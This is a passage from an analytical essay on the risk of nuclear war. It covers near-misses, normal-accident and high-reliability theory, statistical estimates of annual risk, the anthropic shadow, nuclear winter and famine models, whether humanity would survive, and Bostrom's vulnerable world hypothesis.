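None of those failures led to a nuclear explosion, but people disagree about why. In the usual account, which Weiner (2023) summarises, deterrence fails "safe" because calmer people prevail, technical safeguards work, and leaders who are unsure choose not to fire. On this view, problems are rare exceptions that a country can tolerate for the sake of its security. The other possibility is that the escapes were coincidences and the same forces and procedures would have led to war if a few details had been different.

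Luck here means anything that prevented a disaster but that nobody had arranged for that purpose. The arming switch at Goldsboro was not luck, because engineers had installed it to stop an accidental explosion. It was luck that American and Soviet fighters never met during Maultsby's flight. Many cases are a mixture. Navies train officers to stay calm, but nobody had put Vasili Arkhipov aboard B-59 to restrain its captain.

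### Near-disasters or working safeguards?

Benoît Pelopidas has argued at greatest length that luck mattered. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), he argues that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons is itself dangerous, and disputes the assumption that possessing them automatically frightens leaders into caution. Political and military leaders have long admitted that they were lucky. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), he criticizes scholars for failing to account for this, which he blames on a "survivability bias" in their work.

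The sceptics make two different arguments. Tertrais credits the prudence of the people in charge of the weapons. The political scientist John Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the great powers had little wish to fight one another after the Second World War and would probably have stayed at peace without the bomb. In *How Dangerous?* (2020), Gavin points out that eight more states have built nuclear weapons since 1945 and that nuclear-armed states have been through many crises and even wars without using them. He thinks there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis.

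If Mueller is right, a false alarm will usually reach people who don't expect an attack and who look for a reason to disbelieve it. That fits Petrov's doubts in 1983. But this skepticism offers the least protection in a crisis, when leaders expect an attack, so Mueller's argument is little reassurance about October 1962.

Kennedy and his advisers disagreed about how dangerous that month was. Hellman (2020) collects their estimates in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*. Douglas Dillon recalled thinking that there was no real risk of a nuclear exchange. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put the risk at one in 100, while Kennedy put the chance of war at one in three or higher. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, remembered wondering whether he would live out the week. Most of the advisers had at first favoured air strikes followed by an invasion,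 but neither they nor Kennedy knew that Soviet troops in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against one. The lowest estimates therefore look too low in hindsight, but the plausible range is still wide.

### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

Sociologists had a similar argument about dangerous technologies in general. Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. He argued that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however hard people try to prevent it, because they combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so quickly or rigidly that nobody can intervene in time.

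A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its failures spread slowly and people can improvise. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers understand fairly well how its parts interact. Perrow worried most about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. He called their accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are very rare.

Nuclear forces on alert seem prone to unforeseen interactions, such as the one between test data and the live warning system that began the 1979 NORAD alarm. Launch on warning also leaves little time to intervene.

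A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, was more optimistic. They studied organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that ran dangerous operations with remarkably few accidents. In these high-reliability organisations, leaders put safety first and funded it. Backup equipment and people covered for failures, well-trained staff could act on their own authority, and everyone learned from mistakes.

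The two schools disagree most sharply about backups. Suppose each of three safeguards fails once in 100 emergencies. If the failures are independent, all three fail together only once in a million emergencies. But if a single cause disables all three once in 1,000 emergencies, they fail together about a thousand times as often as the first calculation suggests. Backups also add parts, which create new ways for things to go wrong.

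In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear forces, using formerly classified records. He looked for the near-accidents that Perrow's theory would predict, and found many. The case had seemed to favour the high-reliability school, because the forces had money, discipline and layers of backup, and there had been no accidental nuclear war.

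In his most telling example, the US Air Force kept a B-52 flying near its warning radar at Thule in Greenland in the 1960s as a backup, so that the crew could report whether the radar had been attacked or had merely lost contact. In January 1968 the bomber on that duty caught fire and crashed near the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If one of the bombs had exploded and destroyed the base, commanders in the United States would have lost contact with the radar and the aircraft at the same moment, as they would have expected in a Soviet attack.

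During the Cuban missile crisis, the air force also went ahead with a scheduled test flight of an Atlas missile over the Pacific. Arms Control Wonk (2010) notes that the Soviet Union did not yet have a warning satellite that could have detected the launch. That was luck in the strict sense, because no American safeguard depended on the Soviet Union lacking one.

Sagan also found that the organisations learned poorly, because units had reasons to play down their accidents and secrecy kept the lessons from others. He concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better than high-reliability theory. A defender of high-reliability theory can reply that something stopped every failure before it became a war, which is what layers of protection are for. Perrow's theory also doesn't specify when an accident must happen, so no number of peaceful years could refute it. The Thule crash is harder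 for optimists to explain, because there the safeguard created the danger. Sagan later concluded in *On the Brink*, a review of Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, that accidents will happen and that no goal of American policy requires keeping more than a thousand weapons on a hair trigger.

### What 81 years without nuclear use can prove

Laplace's rule of succession can be used to estimate the risk without settling any of these cases. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule gives the chance that it will happen on the next trial as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). No one has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since Nagasaki. With each year as a trial, the chance for the next year is 1/83, or about 1.2 per cent.

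If the risk stays fixed at 1/83 a year, the chance of at least one nuclear use over a century is 1 − (82/83)^100, or about 70 per cent. But the rule implies that each further year without nuclear use should lower the estimate, to 1/84, then 1/85 and so on. The chance of a century without use is then 82/83 × 83/84 × … × 181/182, which cancels to 82/182, or 45 per cent, so the chance of at least one use is 55 per cent.

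The answers differ because the first calculation treats the rate as known, whereas 1/83 is an average over many possible rates. If the annual risk were equally likely to be zero or 2.4 per cent, the average would be 1.2 per cent. A fixed annual risk of 1.2 per cent would again give about a 70 per cent chance of nuclear use within a century. But with the two possible rates, the chance over a century is either zero or 91 per cent, which averages to only 46 per cent. Someone who accepts Laplace's rule should therefore use the 55 per cent figure.

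The rule is open to question because it comes from a uniform prior, which assumes, before any evidence, that every annual risk from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. That puts the chance of nuclear use in the first year at one half. Applying the same assumption to monthly risk raises the first-year chance to 92 per cent. No sensible observer would have accepted both figures, but after decades of evidence this particular discrepancy has almost disappeared.

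The choice of prior also affects the estimates. Statisticians often use the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on risks close to 0 and 100 per cent. Applied to the same 81 years of evidence, it gives a risk of about 0.6 per cent for the next year, roughly half of Laplace's figure, and 33 per cent for a century, roughly three-fifths of his.

Laplace's rule also assumes that all years are alike. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, object to simple counting partly because the danger changes with world politics. Including 1945 would not help much. It gave a rate of one nuclear war in 72 years when they wrote, but only one country had the bomb in 1945, and it had no reason to fear nuclear retaliation. Counting also ignores close calls, so the rule gives the same answer for 81 calm years as for 81 years full of alarms.

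It is more informative to ask how likely this record would be at different levels of risk.

| Assumed risk per year | Chance of 81 years without nuclear use | Chance of nuclear use in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% | Over 99.9% |
| 3% | 8% | 95% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |

Survival is strong evidence against an average risk of 10 per cent a year, because the chance of surviving this long at that rate would have been one in 5,000. But it favours 0.1 per cent over 1 per cent by only about two to one. At 1 per cent a year, reaching 2026 without nuclear use would have been about as likely as winning a coin toss, yet nuclear use within the next century would still be more likely than not. A low past average is also a poor guide to the present risk if conditions have become more dangerous.

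### Surviving ten close calls

The same reasoning applies to close calls. Suppose there have been ten, and someone considers two hypotheses equally likely. In the first, each close call carried a 10 per cent chance of war, and in the second, 1 per cent. The chance of surviving all ten is 0.9^10, or 35 per cent, on the first hypothesis and 0.99^10, or 90 per cent, on the second.

Bayes's theorem says how far survival should change the odds. The probability of the more dangerous hypothesis is now

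0.35 / (0.35 + 0.90) ≈ 0.28.

The probability that these close calls were very dangerous has fallen from 50 to about 28 per cent. The expected danger of the next one, averaged over both hypotheses, has fallen from 5.5 to 3.5 per cent. Someone who began with a serious suspicion that they were very dangerous should therefore still take it seriously. It would take 31 survived close calls to bring that probability below 5 per cent.

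The calculation also makes it hard to argue that there were many close calls and that each was very risky. Baum and colleagues list 60 incidents that might have threatened nuclear war. If every one had carried a 10 per cent chance of war, the chance of getting through them all would have been only about one in 550. Pessimists have a stronger case if they argue that a few incidents were very dangerous and most were not. A single crisis with a one-in-three chance of war would still end peacefully two times in three, so the peaceful end of the missile crisis is only weak evidence against Kennedy's estimate.

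The example assumes that the ten events were equally dangerous and independent, but the real cases were neither, and several happened within the same few weeks. Because survival alone proves so little, any judgment about luck has to rest mostly on evidence about how people stopped each failure. Bennett suggests comparing crises in which leaders came close to using nuclear weapons with crises in which they did not, to find out which conditions explain the difference.

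### Estimates built from steps

Several researchers have tried to get more out of the record by dividing the path to war into steps, some of which have happened often enough to count. Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, did this in 2008 for a full-scale war between the United States and Russia arising from another crisis like Cuba. He multiplied four numbers:

annual rate of initiating events × chance that one becomes a major crisis × chance that the crisis leads to nuclear use × chance that use becomes full-scale war.

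Hellman took his first two numbers, 6 per cent a year and one third, from history. For each of the other two, he could only offer a range of 10 to 50 per cent. Multiplying the four gives a chance of war between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent a year. Hellman compared this risk to living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants, and called it a lower bound because he had considered only one route to war.

Baum and colleagues point out that the first two numbers come from just three initiating events: the Cuban missile crisis, a threat by Reagan to blockade Cuba again, and NATO's plans for missile defence in Eastern Europe. The number of events doesn't matter much, because if Hellman had counted six, the first number would have doubled and the second would have halved. Their product is about 2 per cent a year either way, which is one Cuban missile crisis in 50 years. The rest of the estimate is judgement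 about what would happen in another such crisis.

Hellman later preferred a cruder method for a first estimate. In his 2020 comments he rejected an annual risk of 10 per cent as too high, since the chance of surviving 60 years at that rate would have been less than one in 500. He rejected 0.1 per cent as too low, because it would mean that current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a full-scale war. That left roughly 1 per cent, or between 0.3 and 3 per cent. Only the upper limit follows from the record, since a risk of 0.1 per cent would also predict a quiet 60 years. The lower limit depends on finding a thousand years of safety implausible, as did most of the roughly 1,000 people Hellman informally polled. He adds that even a 0.1 per cent annual risk would add up to almost a 10 per cent chance over a century.

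*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) examines a different route to nuclear war, in which the United States or Russia fires because it mistakes a false alarm for an attack. It uses a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a failure to the combinations of events that could cause it. In this tree, a false signal passes through NORAD's three levels of conference before a president decides whether to fire. There are separate branches for calm periods and crises, and for ordinary glitches and a terrorist nuclear explosion that officers mistake for an attack by the other power.

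To allow for uncertainty, Barrett and colleagues drew each number at random from a plausible range and repeated the calculation many times. The median result was about 0.9 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.02 to 7 per cent, a 350-fold range. NORAD's records show how often alarms reached the lower conferences, but no top-level conference is known to have taken place, so there are no cases from which to estimate how often a president would fire.

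Barrett and colleagues also assume that Russian procedures work much like American ones. If Soviet leaders planned to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating, as Podvig describes, Soviet false alarms were less dangerous than in the model. Barrett and colleagues also run a version in which neither country would believe an alarm in calm times, but the danger remains in a crisis, when they assume that both countries act on a warning from either satellites or radar rather than waiting for both, as they do in calm times.

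Five years later, Baum and colleagues extended the fault tree to 14 ways a nuclear war could begin. Six start from a real threat, such as a conventional war or a crisis, and the others from a mistaken belief that a nuclear attack is already under way. They decided not to calculate a probability because they thought it would require considerable guesswork and would probably be badly wrong, since experts can't agree on how close the 60 incidents came to nuclear war.

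Another approach is to ask experts. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 110 specialists and 41 experienced forecasters for *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024). The median specialist put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045 at 5 per cent, and the median forecaster put it at 1 per cent. Specialists know more about weapons and doctrine, but they may have entered the field because they thought the danger was high. The forecasters had good records on questions that resolved within a few years, but that skill may not carry over to an event with no precedent.

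| Estimate | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | Any wartime nuclear use | 1.2% |
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale US–Russian war after a crisis like Cuba | 0.02–0.5% |
| Hellman, 2020 | Full-scale nuclear war | 0.3–3% |
| Barrett and colleagues | US or Russian launch on a false alarm | 0.9% (0.02–7%) |
| Specialists surveyed in 2024 | At least 10 million deaths by 2045 | About 0.25% |
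| Forecasters surveyed in 2024 | At least 10 million deaths by 2045 | About 0.05% |

The figures in the table are for different events, so they can differ without contradicting each other. For example, a single short-range nuclear weapon fired at a battlefield would count as an event in the Laplace's rule estimate but in almost none of the others. The figures are also not independent, because Barrett and colleagues took part of their analysis of crises from Hellman.

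Hellman wrote his 2020 comments for a study that Congress had requested from the US National Academies. The resulting report, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), examines the methods but gives no probability of its own, and it treats scarce data and reliance on expert judgement as basic limits. Engineers use similar methods to assess the safety of power plants, but Hellman observes that a cooling pump either works or fails, whereas crises vary continuously in how dangerous they are. According to the research organisation RAND, the American government appears to have no consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. The estimates are useful for showing which assumptions matter, but they don't justify choosing between 0.1 and 1 per cent a year with any confidence.

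### The anthropic shadow

All of these calculations treat survival as ordinary evidence. Some philosophers and scientists have argued that it is not, because nobody would be left to observe a catastrophe that killed everyone. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called the histories that nobody can observe the "anthropic shadow", and claimed that it leads survivors to underestimate the risk.

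Their main example involves volcanic eruptions so large that humanity has only a 10 per cent chance of surviving each one. Suppose such an eruption happens in half of all periods. Out of every 100 periods, 50 would have no eruption, 5 would have one that people survived, and 45 would have a fatal one. Survivors can only look back on the first two kinds, so they would find eruptions in 5 periods out of 55, or one in 11, when the true rate of one in two is five and a half times higher.

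Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. If eruptions were that common, people would almost certainly not have survived long enough to look back on many periods. Survivors should therefore also count their long survival as evidence that eruptions are rare.

People who look back on 11 periods and find one eruption might compare a true rate of one in two with a true rate of one in 11. Surviving all 11 periods is about 280 times more likely at the lower rate. Among survivors, finding just one eruption is about four times more likely at the higher rate. This second effect is the anthropic shadow, but the first is much larger, so together they favour the lower rate by about 70 to 1. Thomas shows that, in general, the two effects cancel with enough periods, so the observed frequency is a reliable guide to the true one.

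The intuition behind the shadow comes from cases of biased sampling. If a researcher seeks out centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, the fact that none of them died young is no evidence for the diet. But if the researcher had picked the same people at random in their youth and all of them reached 100, that would be strong evidence for it. Thomas argues that humanity's position need not resemble the first case. He imagines a Martian who was never in danger and who studies the Earth's history. She could have observed a fatal eruption, so the absence of one is evidence for her that such eruptions are rare. People on Earth know the same history, so they should draw the same conclusion.

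Thomas's argument assumes that we should match our beliefs to the known chances, as with a coin toss, even when the event in question affects how many people exist. He expects this assumption to be controversial. Some rival theories give different weight to the fact that we exist at all, and on those theories the shadow might return in some form.

Baum and colleagues apply the idea to nuclear war, suggesting that the true risk is higher than the record implies because a large war would have removed most of the people now able to study it. But Thomas and the scientists he criticises are concerned with events that could end all life. If a nuclear war left survivors, they would have records of it. At most, the only shadow left would come from the smaller population in histories with a war. Suppose that half of all possible histories since 1945 included a war, and that each war halved the later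 population. Two thirds of all the people in those histories would then live in peaceful ones. Someone who reasons as though they were picked at random from all those people would treat peace as slightly weaker evidence about the risk, but they could still have found themselves in a history with a war. Survivors of a nuclear war in 1962 could have counted it in Laplace's rule, which would now give them 2/83, or 2.4 per cent a year, instead of 1/83.

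## Would a nuclear war have ended humanity?

If humanity could survive a nuclear war and recover from it, even a high chance of such a war would be weak evidence about existential risk. The explosions alone would not kill everyone. Vold and Harris point out that a direct cause of extinction has to reach every person on Earth, as a burst of gamma rays from space might. If nuclear war did cause extinction, it would more likely do so indirectly, by damaging the things survivors need. Researchers worry most about nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would darken and cool the Earth for years.

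### From burning cities to failed harvests

The heat of a nuclear explosion can ignite material kilometres away, and the blast wave starts more fires by wrecking buildings. These fires can produce many times more smoke and dust than the mushroom cloud contains. According to *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a US National Academies review requested by Congress, separate fires can merge into a firestorm where fuel is dense and the weather suits. A firestorm is a single huge fire whose rising hot air draws in wind from all sides and carries smoke upwards. Where fuel is sparser, the fire may instead advance in a line with the wind. Hiroshima had a firestorm in 1945, but Nagasaki did not.

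How long the smoke lasts depends on how high it rises. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain and snow remove most soot within days or weeks. The stratosphere begins roughly 12 kilometres up and has almost no rain, so soot can stay there for years. Soot can also climb higher by absorbing sunlight and warming the air around it, which then rises and carries the soot with it. *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills and colleagues, 2014) calculated that soot in the stratosphere would take 8.7 years to fall to 37 per cent of its original amount. At that rate, nearly a third would remain after ten years. Earlier models gave 4 to 6.5 years, which would leave between 8 and 21 per cent after ten years.

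In climate models, the soot spreads over both hemispheres and temperatures start to fall within weeks. Rainfall declines too, because less water evaporates from a colder surface. Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reports a study by Joshua Coupe in which a very large war lowers global temperatures by nearly 10°C after two or three years, and cuts sunlight at the surface by about 75 per cent and rainfall by 58 per cent. In the last ice age, the Earth was only about 5°C colder than it is now. Crops would ripen late or not at all, especially in the northern countries that export much of the world's grain.

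### Billions without food

In 2022, Lili Xia of Rutgers University and her colleagues estimated the resulting famine by linking models of climate, crops and fisheries. They ran six scenarios, each starting with a different amount of soot already in the stratosphere. The five smaller amounts represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the largest represents a war with attacks on the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Britain, France and Germany.

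| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used on cities | Yield of each (kilotons) | Deaths from explosions | People without food by end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

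In the smallest scenario, calories from the main crops fall by 7 per cent over the first five years, which would be a larger drop than any since records began in 1961. In the largest, they fall by about 90 per cent after three or four years.

The last column depends heavily on what people do. Xia and colleagues assumed that international food trade stops, that people eat all stored food in the first year, and that half the grain now fed to livestock goes to humans. They also assumed that each country gives enough food to as many people as it can keep alive and none to the rest. Under these assumptions, 47 million tonnes of soot could lead to 2.5 billion deaths. With the same harvest, there could be almost no deaths if the world shared its food equally, wasted none at home and gave people all the crops now fed to animals, because there would be enough for everyone.

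*Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026) cites other modelling which suggests that people might prevent most famine deaths, and potentially all of them, if trade continued and they quickly relocated crops, farmed seaweed and grew protein in bioreactors. Jehn wrote with help from an organisation that develops such foods, and he accepts that almost nobody has studied how trade could survive a nuclear war. Even during the much milder rice crisis of 2007–08, several exporting countries restricted sales. The model also leaves out factors that would worsen the famine, including fuel and fertiliser shortages and stronger ultraviolet light.

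By Xia's figures, a war between India and Pakistan could pass Bostrom's 15 per cent threshold for civilisational devastation, because the scenario with 27 million tonnes of soot leaves 21 per cent of the 6.7 billion people in the model without food. But the two countries have about 360 warheads between them, so they could not carry out the scenario in which they drop 500 on each other's cities. The 4,400 weapons in the last row exceed the roughly 4,000 that all nuclear-armed states together now keep on missiles or with aircraft.

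### How much soot would reach the stratosphere?

Xia and colleagues did not model the fires, and the fires are the most disputed part of the theory. The amount of soot that matters for the climate is roughly

area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that burns × soot per tonne burned × share of the soot that reaches the stratosphere.

If each of these five numbers could be half or double the best guess, their product could be up to 32 times too high or too low. The numbers are also linked, since more fuel makes a hotter fire, which lifts more of its smoke. Jehn reports that researchers' estimates range from nuclear winter being impossible to it being guaranteed, depending on how flammable they think modern cities are.

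In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory tried to calculate the fires instead of assuming their results. They used the familiar scenario in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton weapons. They simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke, then put the soot into a climate model. The fires made about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the 5 million in earlier studies, but the vast majority never rose above about 12 kilometres, so the weather soon removed it. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter, and significant effects on global temperature lasted no more than five years and were concentrated in the Arctic.

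Reisner and colleagues also ran their climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot placed 9 to 13 kilometres up, and found cooling similar to that in earlier work. The two sides therefore largely agree about the effects of soot once it is high enough. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) attributes the difference between Reisner's and Mills's results to the source of the soot and the kind of fire that would follow an explosion over a crowded city. If such a city holds enough fuel for a firestorm and the simulated one did not, Reisner's reassuring result does not apply to it.

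The Los Alamos model turned all the carbon that burned into soot, so its soot figure is an upper bound for the fuel it assumed. In 2019 the team added a simulation with far more fuel, which they classed as a firestorm, and still found little soot at great height. Critics object that the smoke over Hiroshima rose higher than the simulation suggests. Wagman and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, studied the same hundred explosions with a different pair of models. They too found that the climate effect depends on how much smoke there is and how high it rises, but their work does not settle the disagreement over those two quantities.

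Both camps cite forest fires as evidence. After large fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20, sunlight heated the smoke and lifted it high into the stratosphere, where it lasted for months. This is good evidence that sunlight can make soot rise. But those fires put at most 20,000 tonnes of soot there, 1/250 of the amount in Xia's smallest scenario, and a forest burns differently from a city of concrete and plastic. Reisner and colleagues cite forest fires and volcanic eruptions to support their conclusion that a limited war is highly unlikely to cause significant cooling.

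Outsiders have trouble checking either side. Jehn complains that the Los Alamos data and code are not easily available, and the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons partly funded the laboratory's study. Most studies that predict severe cooling come from a small group of researchers and share the same modelling data. Los Alamos scientists consider that group's assumptions too pessimistic. Reisner himself told Eos that the effect on climate was still unresolved.

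### What the National Academies concluded

The Academies' committee mainly concluded that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the choice of targets to the effects on society, and is greatest for the fires and their smoke and for how people would respond. It ran no models of its own, and it did not choose between the camps or match any war with a predicted outcome. It asked researchers to stop relying on simple assumptions about how high smoke enters the atmosphere, and to have several teams run the same scenarios through different models. Radioactive fallout was outside its remit.

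The committee also found that many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than now exist. It thought a country at war would more plausibly use about half its arsenal than all of it. It proposed that future studies examine wars with 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads, as well as a single explosion. At the launch of the committee's study, the Academies urged scientists to pay less attention to extreme cases and more to the range of possible outcomes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

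Specialists who met in Stockholm in 2026 still took the severe cases seriously. Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) records discussion of scenarios colder than the coldest part of the last ice age, and of damage to fisheries that would limit how much fish could make up for lost crops. The speakers also stressed that broken supply chains would spread the harm to countries far from the fighting. A scientific panel set up by the United Nations is due to report in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. For now, a famine that kills hundreds of millions of people or more is a serious possibility, but nobody can estimate its probability with much confidence.

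### What extinction would require

Even in Xia's largest scenario, about a billion people remain after subtracting the 360 million killed by explosions and the 5.3 billion without food from the model's population of 6.7 billion. More would die later, because harvests are worst in the third and fourth years. But a war that eventually killed 99.9 per cent of today's population would still leave 8 million people alive.

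Humanity would die out only if cold, hunger, radiation, disease and violence together killed every group on every continent and island before the sky cleared. Some places would fare much better than others. The sea cools less than the land, and in the largest scenario the growth of ocean plants, on which fish depend, falls by 37 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for crops. Australian wheat does fairly well in all the scenarios because temperatures there stay suitable. Most contamination of soil and water would be near the explosions.

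These are the main reasons most specialists consider extinction unlikely. Vold and Harris cite three works for that view. One is from 1982, a year before the first nuclear winter study, so it is weaker evidence about famine, but some people also survive in the newer models.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates a one in 1,000 chance that nuclear war and the famine after it will end humanity within the next century, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. He thinks New Zealand and south-eastern Australia would probably escape attack, and that the sea would protect them from the worst of the cold. Shortform's *The Threat of Nuclear War Has Us on the Precipice* summarises his view that people could also plant cold-tolerant crops or farm algae, though he admits that much about nuclear winter is uncertain.

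Ord's figure combines the chance of a war with the chance that it would be fatal to humanity. If the chance of a full-scale war this century were 10 per cent, his estimate would imply that about one such war in 100 would end humanity. If the chance were 63 per cent, equivalent to a risk of 1 per cent a year, it would imply about one in 630. Nobody can test such numbers against experience, so they are best read as a summary of Ord's reasons.

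Those reasons have critics on both sides. *Why I'm less optimistic than Toby Ord about New Zealand* questions how well the country would cope. New Zealand imports all its refined fuel, and without diesel and imported fertiliser its farms would produce much less. Xia and colleagues also expect refugees to arrive there and in Australia. These problems could cause a famine in New Zealand, but killing everyone there would take much more. On the other hand, in a discussion of *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, one commenter thinks Ord's estimate is too high as a figure for extinction.

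The same commenter argues that most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons is indirect. A war might leave humanity less able to handle a later danger, or help a brutal regime establish itself permanently. Ord thinks a permanent collapse of civilisation is also unlikely, since places such as New Zealand could preserve much of it, but climate models cannot predict what survivors would build.

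### Today's arsenals and larger ones

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) say they think that even a full-scale war between the nuclear powers would be unlikely to cause a catastrophic nuclear winter with today's arsenals. They think one would be much more likely if arsenals were orders of magnitude larger, which a vast expansion of industry could make possible.

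For the first claim, they rely on Rodriguez's *How bad would nuclear winter caused by a US-Russia nuclear exchange be?* (2019). Rodriguez expects the United States and Russia to aim mainly at each other's nuclear forces, and silos and bases contain much less to burn than cities do. Assuming nuclear winter research is broadly right, she estimates 13 to 67 million tonnes of smoke and 1.6 to 4.2°C of cooling. Her smoke estimate is far below the 150 million tonnes in Xia's largest scenario. But if most of the smoke is soot that reaches the stratosphere, some amounts in this range would leave 0.9 to 2.5 billion people without food in Xia's model. Her estimate is therefore better evidence that humanity would survive than that there would be no catastrophic famine.

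The second claim is plausible, although the damage would not grow in proportion to the number of warheads. A city can burn only once, and the Academies' committee noted that extra smoke has less effect once the sky is dark. A much larger arsenal could do more damage mainly by burning more places, including small towns and neutral countries.

The false alarms of 1979 to 1983 came when the world had several times as many warheads as now, so a war then could have been worse than any Ord had in mind for the coming century. Still, suppose that Kennedy was right to put the chance of war in October 1962 at one in three, and that one such war in 100 would have ended humanity. The crisis would then have carried a one-in-300 chance of extinction, which is alarming but too low to call a narrow escape. The nuclear record is much stronger evidence about how governments, armed forces and individual officers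 handle a weapon that could kill billions of people than about the risk of extinction. A technology that could kill everyone would require a better record, because nobody would survive the first failure to learn from it.

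## Does growing technological power bring new ways to destroy civilisation?

A nuclear war probably would not end humanity, but nuclear weapons are only part of the case for worrying about technology. The more general argument is that people keep finding more powerful ways to change the world, that some of these can destroy as well as build, and that the means of restraining their use improve more slowly. If that is right, nuclear weapons are an early example of a danger that will recur in other forms.

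### From the hydrogen bomb to the laboratory bench

In 1925 the world's armies had only chemical explosives. By the 1980s the explosive power available to them had grown roughly ten-thousandfold. All the bombs that aircraft dropped in the Second World War had the combined power of about 3 million tonnes of TNT, while the nuclear arsenals of the mid-1980s had the power of more than 10,000 million tonnes.

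The mathematician John von Neumann (1955) anticipated this growth in *Can We Survive Technology?*, while serving on the US Atomic Energy Commission. He wrote that, for the explosives of 1980, "the globe is dangerously small, its political units dangerously unstable". He argued that societies had absorbed the effects of earlier technologies by spreading over more territory, which would no longer be possible once those effects were as large as the Earth.

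In July 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others issued *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, which led to the Pugwash conferences of scientists. They wrote as members of a species "whose continued existence is in doubt". They reported that experts considered the worst results possible rather than certain, though the experts who knew most were the gloomiest. They also expected governments to break any ban on hydrogen bombs once a war had begun, so they asked governments to renounce war altogether.

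*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Michael Nielsen, 2023) quotes a 1978 passage in which the astronomer Carl Sagan considered why nobody has seen signs of alien civilisations. One explanation is that they all destroy themselves, but Sagan thought such despair premature. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), he expected some civilisations to survive by limiting what they allowed themselves to do, and others to perish. He also noticed that protection can be hard to separate from danger, because a space programme that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push a harmless one towards it.

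Later writers worried more about what individuals could do. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000) that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large state programmes, but genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might require little more than knowledge. He also warned that the products of these technologies might copy themselves. In *Our Final Century* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees gave present civilisation no better than even odds of lasting until 2100. He also bet that biological terror or error would cause a million casualties in a single event by the end of 2020. Covid-19 caused far more, but it supports Rees only if the virus came from a laboratory, and scientists still disagree about whether it did.

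Von Neumann was right about the explosives, but the catastrophe he feared has not happened. Destructive power can also shrink. Governments have eliminated more than four fifths of the warheads that existed in 1986, although the knowledge of how to build them remains.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom turned these worries into a hypothesis. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many balls, mostly white and none black. They cannot put a ball back, because an invention cannot be un-invented.

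His main illustration is "easy nukes", an imagined world in which nuclear bombs can be made from glass, metal and a battery. If Szilard discovered how to make them in 1933, he could persuade other physicists to keep quiet only by explaining the danger, which would spread the secret. If he told nobody, someone else would soon make the same discovery. A government that believed him could close every university physics department, but the dismissed physicists would wonder what it was hiding, and some would work it out. Foreign scientists would also discover the method independently.

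After losing a few cities, governments might try to remove the ingredients for nuclear bombs. They could hardly do without metal, but they could seize glass and batteries, raid homes and execute people who kept them. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, order breaks down and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb. The survivors would remember the method, so the danger would return as soon as they could make sheet glass and electric current again.

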